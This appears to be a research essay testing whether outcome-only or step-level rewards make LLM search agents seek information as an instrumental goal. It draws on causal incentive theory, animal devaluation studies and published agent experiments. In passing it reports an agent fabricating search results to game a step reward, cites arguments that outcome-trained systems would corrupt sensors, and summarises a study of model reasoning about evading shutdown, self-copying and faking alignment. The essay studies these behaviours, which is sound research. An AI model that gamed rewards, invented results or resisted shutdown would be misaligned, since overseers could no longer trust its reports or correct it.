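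### The case for yes

If training rewards every useful search, that reward is enough to explain why the model searches. The model would probably search whether or not it had learned that searching leads to better answers, so its searching is weak evidence of an instrumental tendency. If only answers earn reward, searching could gain a lasting advantage in training only by affecting those answers. A model without the tendency would then be less likely to search, so a rise in searching would be stronger evidence of it.

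Here is the argument with invented numbers. Suppose that before looking at the model's behaviour, we give the tendency a probability of 0.2.

| | Outcome-only reward | Step-level reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that searching rises, with the tendency | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that searching rises, without it | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the tendency after seeing the rise | 0.43 | 0.21 |

With outcome-only reward, the rise moves the probability from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. With step-level reward, it moves the probability only to 0.18 / 0.86, or about 0.21.

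I find no fault with the form of this argument, but its result depends heavily on the 0.3 probability that a model without the tendency would search more. If that probability is 0.5, the result under outcome-only reward falls to 0.31. At 0.7, it falls to 0.24, and the advantage over step-level reward nearly disappears.

The argument also gives both models the same starting probability. Step-level reward might make the tendency more likely to develop, because a model that rarely makes a useful search has little chance to learn that searching helps. If the starting probability under step-level reward were 0.4, the searching would raise it only to 0.41. The searching would still be weak evidence, but the model would be about as likely to have the tendency as the outcome-only model.

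### Outcome reward reinforces queries too

Calling the searches in outcome-only training "unrewarded" is misleading, because GRPO gives every query token in a correct attempt the same positive advantage as the answer tokens. In that sense, outcome-only and step-level training both reinforce queries directly.

A defender of the argument can reply that the two schemes reinforce different queries. Over many attempts, outcome-only reward favours a query only if it makes a right answer more likely, whereas StepSearch rewards a query for finding a new document even if the agent already knew the answer. This seems to describe correctly what training favours, but it doesn't show what the model learns, because a crude habit can get almost as much reward as a sensible policy.

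Suppose that on 80% of questions, searching raises the model's accuracy from 0.2 to 0.7. On the other 20%, the model can usually answer correctly without searching, and searching lowers its accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90.

| Rule the model follows | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Never search | 0.35 |
| Always search | 0.74 |
| Search only when it doesn't know | 0.75 |

Learning to search every time gains 0.39, and learning to tell the two kinds of question apart adds only another 0.01, which training noise could easily hide. The PPO agent that searched about twice on both single-fact and multi-hop questions may have learned something close to searching every time.

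A rise in searching under outcome-only reward is therefore good evidence that searching was useful on average in training, but weaker evidence that the model searches when, and because, searching is useful. A model that searches out of habit would show the same rise, so the 0.3 in the calculation is probably too low for question sets where lookup nearly always helps.

### Searching that was there before training

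Prompts, format rewards and pretraining can all cause some of the searching. Alparslan and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can concentrate probability on solutions the base model could already produce. If that holds for search agents, training may have amplified an existing routine more than it taught a new one.

Pretraining and the prompt influence both kinds of agent, so they can't by themselves explain why the agent with a useless search engine stopped searching. Training evidently kept the search routine only where it helped. A routine can be instrumental wherever it came from, just as a person can copy a method from someone else and keep using it because it works.

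But the reply is only partly convincing, because a habit of searching on every question would also fail to develop if the engine returned random passages throughout training.

Rewards for making tool calls are a bigger problem. If the reward includes a term that rises with the first three calls, or if the agent must search before its answer can count, the training directly explains some of the searching. These agents belong in the right-hand column of the calculation, even if their developers call the training outcome-based.

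### Step rewards that don't favour more searching

The 0.85 is reasonable if the step reward is a fixed amount for every search, or a coverage bonus that the agent keeps whatever it answers, but not if the step reward meets the condition of Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem. Under that condition, searching increases the total reward only if it improves the answer, so the model has no reason to treat searching as an end.

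Few of the published rewards meet that condition, and even with one that does, a finite training run may not reach the best policy. But a step reward that doesn't meet the condition can still leave the number of searches roughly unchanged. Huang and colleagues' query credit, for example, barely changed how often their agent searched.

If the chance of more searching without the tendency is 0.35 under this kind of credit, the final probability of the tendency is 0.39, close to the 0.43 for outcome-only reward. Behaviour that a reward doesn't favour can therefore remain informative. The agent's *better queries* are weaker evidence of the tendency because the credit directly reinforced them.

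### Supervising steps to limit unrequested strategies

The possibility that a model will find its own means to a reward is also why Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for supervising its steps. They wrote *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They argue that a system trained on outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game the measure of success, and that a sufficiently capable system will corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is the easiest way to get a high score. They would prefer systems made of steps that people understand, with each step judged by whether it is sensible.

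One design for a question-answering system uses separate networks to write search queries, extract relevant passages and summarise them. Each network learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own task. A system that learns whichever queries lead to highly rated answers falls between this step-level approach and outcome-only training.

On this view, most step-level rewards for search agents are outcome rewards on a smaller scale. StepSearch's information gain and Huang and colleagues' coverage credit depend on what a query returned, and nobody judges beforehand whether the query was reasonable. StepSearch's search-key reward comes closer to judging the query itself, since it compares the wording with approved examples, but one of StepSearch's agents still made up search results. This isn't a fair test of Ought's proposal, because an automatic comparison of wording is a poor substitute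 for a person checking the step, but it does show that agents can still game rewards when individual steps are scored.

Ought concedes that end-to-end training has usually beaten more structured systems in vision and language. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* provides some evidence on the other side. Its model for scoring solutions was much more reliable when people had labelled the individual steps, though OpenAI didn't know how far this would extend beyond mathematics.

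If Stuhlmüller and Byun are right, outcome-only training leaves models more freedom to find means that nobody asked for. This supports the view that unrewarded searching is better evidence of an instrumental tendency, because a model's strategy is more informative when training left the choice open. Search-R1 is a mild example at best, since its prompt suggested searching and its developers wanted it to.

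### From one task to most goals

Under either reward, these agents learned to search as a means of answering encyclopedia questions. The questions came from data sets where lookup was likely to help, so the success of searching adds little to the claim that agents with very different goals would gather information too. One can argue that it still counts as some evidence, since any claim about most goals has to build on particular cases, and this case could have turned out otherwise.

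Gallow's deeper doubt about such claims, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but trying to become one isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. When people say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to get something, they may establish that having it would help and then conclude that the system will pursue it. To support that conclusion, they also need to consider the drawbacks of pursuing it and the alternatives.

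A missing fact is as useful to GiGPO's agent as to Search-R1's. But GiGPO discounts the reward for each additional step, and its agent searched less in all five of Zhao and colleagues' settings.

Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires came at random from the space of all possible desires. For any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later and, in many simple decisions, acts that preserve its desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards enhancing its cognition or acquiring resources.

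Gallow's method can also give a rough idea of how strong a bias towards information might be. For example, an agent might face a choice between two acts, with an optional free observation beforehand that has two equally likely results. If the agent's desires for each combination of looking or not, result, and act are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, looking first is best about 58% of the time. If the agent had no desires about looking itself, Good's theorem would apply and looking would never be worse than not looking. So even when looking is free, the strength of the convergence depends on how likely agents are to care about looking itself.

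Gallow also gives a case where an agent pays to avoid information. A predictor that is never wrong has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one back. If the agent learns the prediction, it will see no point in handing one back, so it can expect to have received nothing. If it pays 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, it will later hand one back and end up with 9. The case relies on a particular theory of rational choice and a very unusual situation, so it works better as a counterexample to a universal claim than as a forecast about search agents.

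Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't provide what the arguments require.

There is also direct evidence against treating one instrumental behaviour as a sign of others. Alparslan and colleagues tested versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from different stages of training on 76 tasks about topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of responses with instrumental reasoning was 25% after training on example responses and 38% after a round of DPO. In the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, it reached 46% early on and fell to 12% by the end. Two AI judges agreed on only 69% of the labels on average, so the exact levels are uncertain. Still, rewarding outcomes didn't steadily increase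 this kind of reasoning, and a search agent's tendency to search Wikipedia is little reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

### What each reward makes useful

A formal definition helps separate the incentives a reward creates from what a model learns. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and link an agent's decision to its utility. For a search agent in training, the utility is the reward.

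They define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X*. Imagine that *X* took the value it would have had under some decision *d*, while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. There is an incentive if this changes expected utility under every optimal policy:

E[*U* with *X* as *d* would make it] ≠ E[*U*]

They prove that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through *X* to the utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of probabilities and effects produces the incentive.

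The diagrams for three kinds of reward are:

- **Outcome-only:** query → retrieved evidence → answer → reward
- **Coverage bonus:** the same path, plus an arrow from retrieved evidence straight to reward
- **Reward for any search:** the outcome-only path, plus an arrow from query straight to reward

(The answer is really a second decision. The theorem covers only one, so these diagrams hold the model's way of answering fixed.)

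In all three diagrams, retrieved evidence is on a path from the query to the reward, so each scheme can create an incentive to obtain it. The coverage bonus adds a path from the evidence to the reward that bypasses the answer, but the path test can't measure how strong each path is. It would allow an incentive even if the search engine returned random passages, since irrelevant passages can still affect the answer.

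In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a finer test based on an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good if it also guaranteed that outcome. Their example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. If the robot were guaranteed to have the beans, it could skip getting them, so getting the beans was an instrumental goal. They prove that intended outcomes must lie on the same kind of path that Everitt and colleagues identified.

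We can apply the test to an agent that maximises its reward. Suppose that on an unfamiliar question it is right 20% of the time from memory and 70% after searching, while on a familiar question it is right 90% of the time from memory and 85% after searching. The coverage bonus, where there is one, is worth 0.20 per question.

| Reward and question | Searches | Doesn't search, but is right as often as if it had | Doesn't search, but gets the bonus |
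| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome-only, unfamiliar | 0.70 | 0.70 | – |
| Coverage bonus, unfamiliar | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Coverage bonus, familiar | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

With outcome-only reward, the agent searches only to get right answers, since not searching is just as good when right answers are guaranteed. With the coverage bonus on an unfamiliar question, guaranteeing either right answers or the bonus is not enough alone, but guaranteeing both gives 0.90, so the agent has two reasons to search. On the familiar question, guaranteeing the bonus alone is enough, and the agent searches for the bonus even though doing so makes it somewhat less accurate.

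In every row, the agent would do just as well if it were handed the evidence without searching. Obtaining evidence is therefore an instrumental goal under both schemes by Ward and colleagues' definition, but the schemes differ in what the evidence is for. The best case I can make for answering yes is that a search under outcome-only reward can serve only the answer, while a search under a coverage bonus may serve the answer, the bonus or both.

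### What the trained network has learned

All of that assumes the agent wants its reward and pursues it optimally, but a trained network may do neither. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin.

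The first agent had learned to go right because that led to the coin, and it kept going right when the coin was elsewhere, even though nobody had rewarded going right for its own sake. This is a problem for the view that unrewarded searching is better evidence of an instrumental tendency, because outcome-only reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will use a means only when it serves the goal. A search agent trained on questions where lookup nearly always helped might similarly learn to search before answering any question.

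Ward and colleagues have a behavioural version of their definition of intention that requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this matches the definition based on the agent's reasons if the agent adapts optimally to every change and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. Language models meet these conditions at best approximately, and the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably just made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

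Several tests could show whether a search agent searches out of habit or as a means to an answer. One is to give the agent the evidence and see whether it still searches. A step-trained agent could pass this test by not searching, and an outcome-trained agent could fail it.

Rewarded searching could also become informative if it spread to tasks where it earned nothing. Suppose a model earned coverage rewards on Wikipedia questions and later worked on software, where searching the code went unrewarded. The old reward would be a poor explanation if the model searched only when it lacked something it needed. If the chance of this selective searching is 0.6 with an instrumental tendency and 0.1 without one, the step-trained model's probability of having the tendency would rise from 0.21 to 0.61, well above the 0.43 that the outcome-trained model reached from its searching in training. If the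 model searched just as much when it had everything it needed, its searching would look more like a habit or an end in itself.

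## Tests that separate a habit from a means to an end

An agent that searches as a means to an answer should stop when searching no longer helps, while one that searches out of habit should carry on. Researchers can test this by making search useless after training, or by changing the training so that gathering information no longer increases reward. They can also check whether the searching carries over to a new task, and whether other convergent behaviours appear too.

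### The devaluation test in animals

Psychologists test for habits in animals with outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson helped establish in the 1980s. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to earn food, for example by pressing a lever. The experimenters then pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. If the rat later stops pressing, they call the pressing goal-directed, and if it continues, they call it a habit.

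A gentler version of the test makes the animal full instead of ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice could eat either the flavour they had been working for or a different one for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Pressing earned nothing during the test, so the mice couldn't learn anything new from the results.

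Adams found that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after overtraining, and later studies replicated this result, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. A behaviour that starts as a means to an end can therefore become a habit with more training. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the devaluation is incomplete.

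For a search agent, the closest equivalent to feeding the mouse is to include in the prompt the evidence it would otherwise search for. Breaking the search engine is a little different. The agent still needs the evidence and has to find out that searching won't get it, so a few more searches would be sensible.

### When the search tool breaks

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) broke the search tool for seven agents (Search-R1, two Claude models and four open models). Each agent had eight actions to answer a HotpotQA question, and each failed search returned a paragraph from another question. The researchers then asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful.

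The agents called 97–100% of the failed results useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The agents may have kept searching because they expected the next query to work. To check this, Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked three of the open models how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. This is the most habit-like result in the study, although a model's stated probabilities may not reflect what controls its searching.

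The original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the prompt stated both, the 7–8B models gave most of their answers on the last possible action. Raising the limit from eight actions to sixteen moved their answers to the sixteenth, so they were responding to the deadline and not to the useless results.

Search-R1 also largely failed to stop searching when its results gave it reason to. Forcing it to answer after five useless results raised its average success from 0.403 to 0.427. By contrast, Jin and colleagues' agent soon stopped searching when its search engine was useless throughout training. The study has no agent like StepSearch, so it can't show whether rewarding retrieval makes agents better or worse at stopping.

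Useless results can also stop an agent from using what it knows. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models on hard web-research questions after removing every document that supported the right answer. Without any tools, the models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they could search the remaining documents, they answered only 6.2%. Some of those documents were deliberately misleading, which probably explains part of the drop. The experiment measured accuracy and not the number of searches, so it doesn't show how long the agents kept looking.

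### Questions that searching can't answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Giving nine models a search tool raised their accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but on the unanswerable ones, correct refusals fell from 54.7% to 47.7% of responses.

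They also replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection that had no Wikipedia pages. The cost per correct response rose to 3.6 times its previous level, which they attribute to many more searches. Those searches aren't clearly a habit, because a weak source can justify extra tries, as it may have for the BM25 agent. Their conversations with GPT-4o-mini are more suggestive of a habit. After several answerable questions, the model was less likely to decline an unanswerable one, as if it were continuing a pattern.

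The choice of training questions also matters. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, and it declined to answer only 0.5% of test questions. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, it declined 52.2%, and its accuracy fell from 0.472 to 0.305. A version that had first imitated a stronger model's searches declined just 1.8% after training on the same mix. They counted refusals rather than searches, but the result suggests that the same reward can produce quite different habits in models with different starting points.

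### Searching for what the agent already knows

No published experiment seems to have put the answer in the prompt and counted the model's searches. The closest experiments use questions that the model can answer from memory.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the best-matched comparison of outcome-only and step-level rewards on such searches in *HiPRAG*. They put each search query to the model as an ordinary question and counted the search as needless if the model gave the same answer without searching. They counted a step without a search as a missed search if it contained an error. A correct, well-formatted attempt earned a reward of 1 plus 0.4 times its share of good steps, so one with three good steps out of four earned 1.3.

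In all six pairs of agents trained with and without this bonus, it lowered the share of needless searches, by 0.6 to 4.3 percentage points, and the share of missed searches, by 2.1 to 18.9 points. The 3B agent missed more of the necessary searches (52.7%, up from 47.5%) when the bonus covered only needless ones. Covering only missed searches reduced that figure to 16.9% but slightly increased needless searches.

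The agents searched in the way the bonus rewarded. But this bonus rewarded good judgement about when to search, so the experiment can't show how a reward for *finding evidence* affects an agent that doesn't need any.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did test an agent of that kind, StepSearch, alongside outcome-only agents. It measured how often each agent searched on questions it could answer without searching, and what share of all its searches were redundant. The table shows averages over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

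| Agent | What it earned besides the answer reward | Searches per question | Searched on questions it could answer from memory | Redundant searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | Nothing | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| Tang and colleagues' GRPO agent | Nothing | 2.94 | 100.0% | 15.4% |
| StepSearch | Credit for new evidence | 1.69 | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| HiPRAG | Credit for good steps | 2.19 | 100.0% | 19.5% |
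| SAAS | Penalty for needless searches | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

Search-R1 looks more selective than StepSearch, but the reward may not be the reason. StepSearch's format rule required a search, so a figure near 100% is unsurprising. Tang and colleagues' own outcome-only agent also reached 100%, as did their 3B and 4B versions on every question set. The paper doesn't say that they retrained the other agents under matching conditions. (Wu and colleagues put their best HiPRAG agent's needless searches at 2.3%, so these rates aren't comparable across studies either.)

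In Tang and colleagues' outcome-only training, the share of attempts that included a search was close to 100% by step 50. This is evidence against the idea that agents must search selectively when searching itself is unrewarded. It doesn't prove that searching had become a habit, though, because the reward didn't penalize searches. In that case, an agent that uses search only as a means to an end has no reason to skip one that might help.

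SAAS adds a search penalty that depends on the question. During training, the model attempts each question four times with search and four times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, each search in a correct attempt lowers the reward by 0.05. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies to searches beyond the smallest number needed. This cut searching by two-thirds compared with the GRPO agent, while accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. A model can therefore learn to search more selectively, but here the reward directly penalized unnecessary searches.

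### Agents that explore without a reward for exploring

Information is useful only if the agent can act on it later. Rentschler and Roberts (*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, 2025) tested this by removing the conditions that make it useful. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on records of random play to predict the reward from each possible action. At test time, the model used those predictions to choose actions, with no bonus for exploring.

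In one task, the agent repeatedly chose among three slot-machine arms with fixed but unknown chances of paying out. In the other, it crossed a small grid with holes and earned more for reaching the goal quickly. Each arrangement lasted for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it. The table gives total reward on a scale where random play scores 0 and play with perfect knowledge scores 1.

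| Condition | Slot machines | Grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 episodes per arrangement on average, 1,024 tokens of memory | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens of memory | −0.052 | – |
| No credit for later episodes | Little change | 0.408 |

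On the slot machines, with long arrangements and enough memory, the agent beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614. On one grid, it evidently learned the layout as it went, spending about 9% of its time in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth onwards.

The scores don't quite establish Rentschler and Roberts's conclusion that exploration vanishes without recurring tasks or memory. If the arrangement changes after every episode, even an agent that explores constantly will score about 0, because nothing it learns is useful next time. An agent that explores and then forgets will also score about 0. To show that exploring stopped, Rentschler and Roberts would need to compare the agents' choices, as well as their rewards, across these conditions.

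Without credit for later episodes, the agent has no incentive to give up reward now for information it can use later. Yet on the slot machines it still began with varied choices and settled down as evidence accumulated. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's predictions vary with the details of its recent history, much as if it were sampling from a range of plausible rewards, which would produce Thompson sampling by accident. They haven't established this mechanism, but if it is right, an agent can gather useful information as a side effect of uncertainty, even when its behaviour looks instrumental. On the grid, however, credit for later episodes raised the score from 0.408 to 0.670.

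Useful exploration can also fail to develop. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, studied a slot machine whose first arm always paid an above-average amount, although another arm might pay more. Early in training, an agent can't reliably exploit a better arm, so trying other arms lowers its reward and it learns to stop. An agent trained on total reward with RL², a standard method, scored 56.1. Norman and Clune's method, which trains exploring and exploiting separately before combining them, scored 127.7. An agent may therefore fail to gather information because it couldn't use that information early in training, even if it would have benefited later.

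### Searching on a new task

A model that had learned to search as a general means of filling gaps in its knowledge should also search on tasks where searching had never earned a reward. The tests of search agents described so far don't check this, because they change the search engine or the question set but still have the agent answer questions. The same is true of *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), whose agent trained on a stored copy of part of the web and then used live web search. Success there shows that the agent can handle a different source of text, but its training had already rewarded searching.

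A better test would give the agent a different task, such as repairing a program, and a lookup tool that the prompt describes but doesn't recommend. In half the cases, the agent would lack a fact it needs. The test should also be run on the model before training, since it may already look things up when it works on code. If training increased lookups only in the cases where a fact was missing, that would be evidence that the agent searches as a means to an end rather than out of habit.

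### Other convergent behaviours

Alparslan and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how other convergent behaviours change during training. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, the model they tested, instrumental reasoning rose and then fell. The table shows how often GPT-4o found this reasoning in the responses to the 76 prompts, and how often a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed.

| Stage | Rate | 95% interval | Judges agreed |
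| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training on example responses | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The headline figures overstate how much reinforcement learning contributed to the early rise. The rate was already 38.2% before reinforcement learning began, and the rise to 46.1% is a net change of six prompts. Step 200 had the highest rate of 13 intermediate checkpoints, so some of the peak may be luck. The judges also agreed least at that checkpoint.

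The evidence for the final drop is stronger. Between the first and last stages in the table, 13 prompts changed from instrumental to non-instrumental, and three changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues also found a drop in the 32B version, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

None of this shows whether OLMo's training made it gather more information. The six categories of prompt cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model describes what it would do in an imagined situation, and one prompt asks for steps that humans "may not immediately notice". A model could become much more inclined to look things up without its score changing. Running the same prompts on a search agent before and after outcome-only training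 would at least measure information-gathering and these other behaviours in the same model.

### A matched experiment

Wu and colleagues varied the step reward in matched pairs, and Zhang, Wan and colleagues broke the tool after training. Combining the two methods would directly test whether unrewarded searching is more instrumental than rewarded searching.

One test would train two versions of the same model, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same questions, whose supporting passages are known to be in the collection. One version would be rewarded only for correct answers. The other would also get a bonus for evidence coverage, even when its answer is wrong. The bonus should go to the whole attempt, because crediting individual queries, as Huang and colleagues did, hardly changed how often the agent searched. Both versions need the same prompt and action limit, and neither should have a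 format rule that requires a search. Five training runs of each would give some idea of the noise.

After training, freeze the weights and give both versions, and the starting model, the same new questions under four conditions:

- **Normal:** the engine works and the agent needs it.
- **Irrelevant:** the prompt already contains the supporting passages.
- **Useless:** the engine returns random passages, and the prompt says so.
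- **Costly:** the prompt puts a price on each search.

The test should include some prices low enough that searching is still worthwhile. If searching raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.8, and a right answer earns 1 point, one search is worth 0.2 points. An agent using search as a means should search when the price is 0.05 points but not when it is 0.30. Failing to adjust would be only weak evidence of habit, however, since several of the models in Zhang, Wan and colleagues' study handled stated prices badly.

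Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' warning applies to the other conditions. An agent that hasn't understood the supplied passages has a good reason to keep searching, so before counting a search as habitual, the researchers should turn off the search tool and check that the agent can answer from those passages. They should also ask it, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether another search would help.

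The irrelevant and useless conditions together can separate three explanations for an agent's searching.

| What drives the searching | Passages already supplied | Engine known to be useless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting the answer right | Stops | Stops |
| Collecting evidence for its own sake | Continues | Stops |
| Habit | Continues | Continues |

If the outcome-only version stops searching in both conditions and the coverage version doesn't, then unrewarded searching was the better sign of an instrumental tendency, at least for this model and these questions. The coverage version's behavior with the useless engine would then show whether it had learned to value evidence or just to search. If both versions stop in both conditions, the bonus didn't prevent the coverage version from learning to search as a means to an end, and its rewarded searching is about as good a sign of an instrumental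 tendency as the outcome-only version's unrewarded searching.

If the outcome-only version keeps searching while the coverage version stops, that would reverse the usual argument. It would suggest that rewarding new evidence taught the agent to notice when there was none to find. If both versions and the starting model keep searching, that would point to pretraining or the prompt. If only the starting model stops, that would mean both kinds of training had created a habit.

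Versions of the agent saved early and late in training would also be worth testing. If the early versions stop searching and the late ones continue, the searching began as a means and became a habit, as lever-pressing does in overtrained animals.
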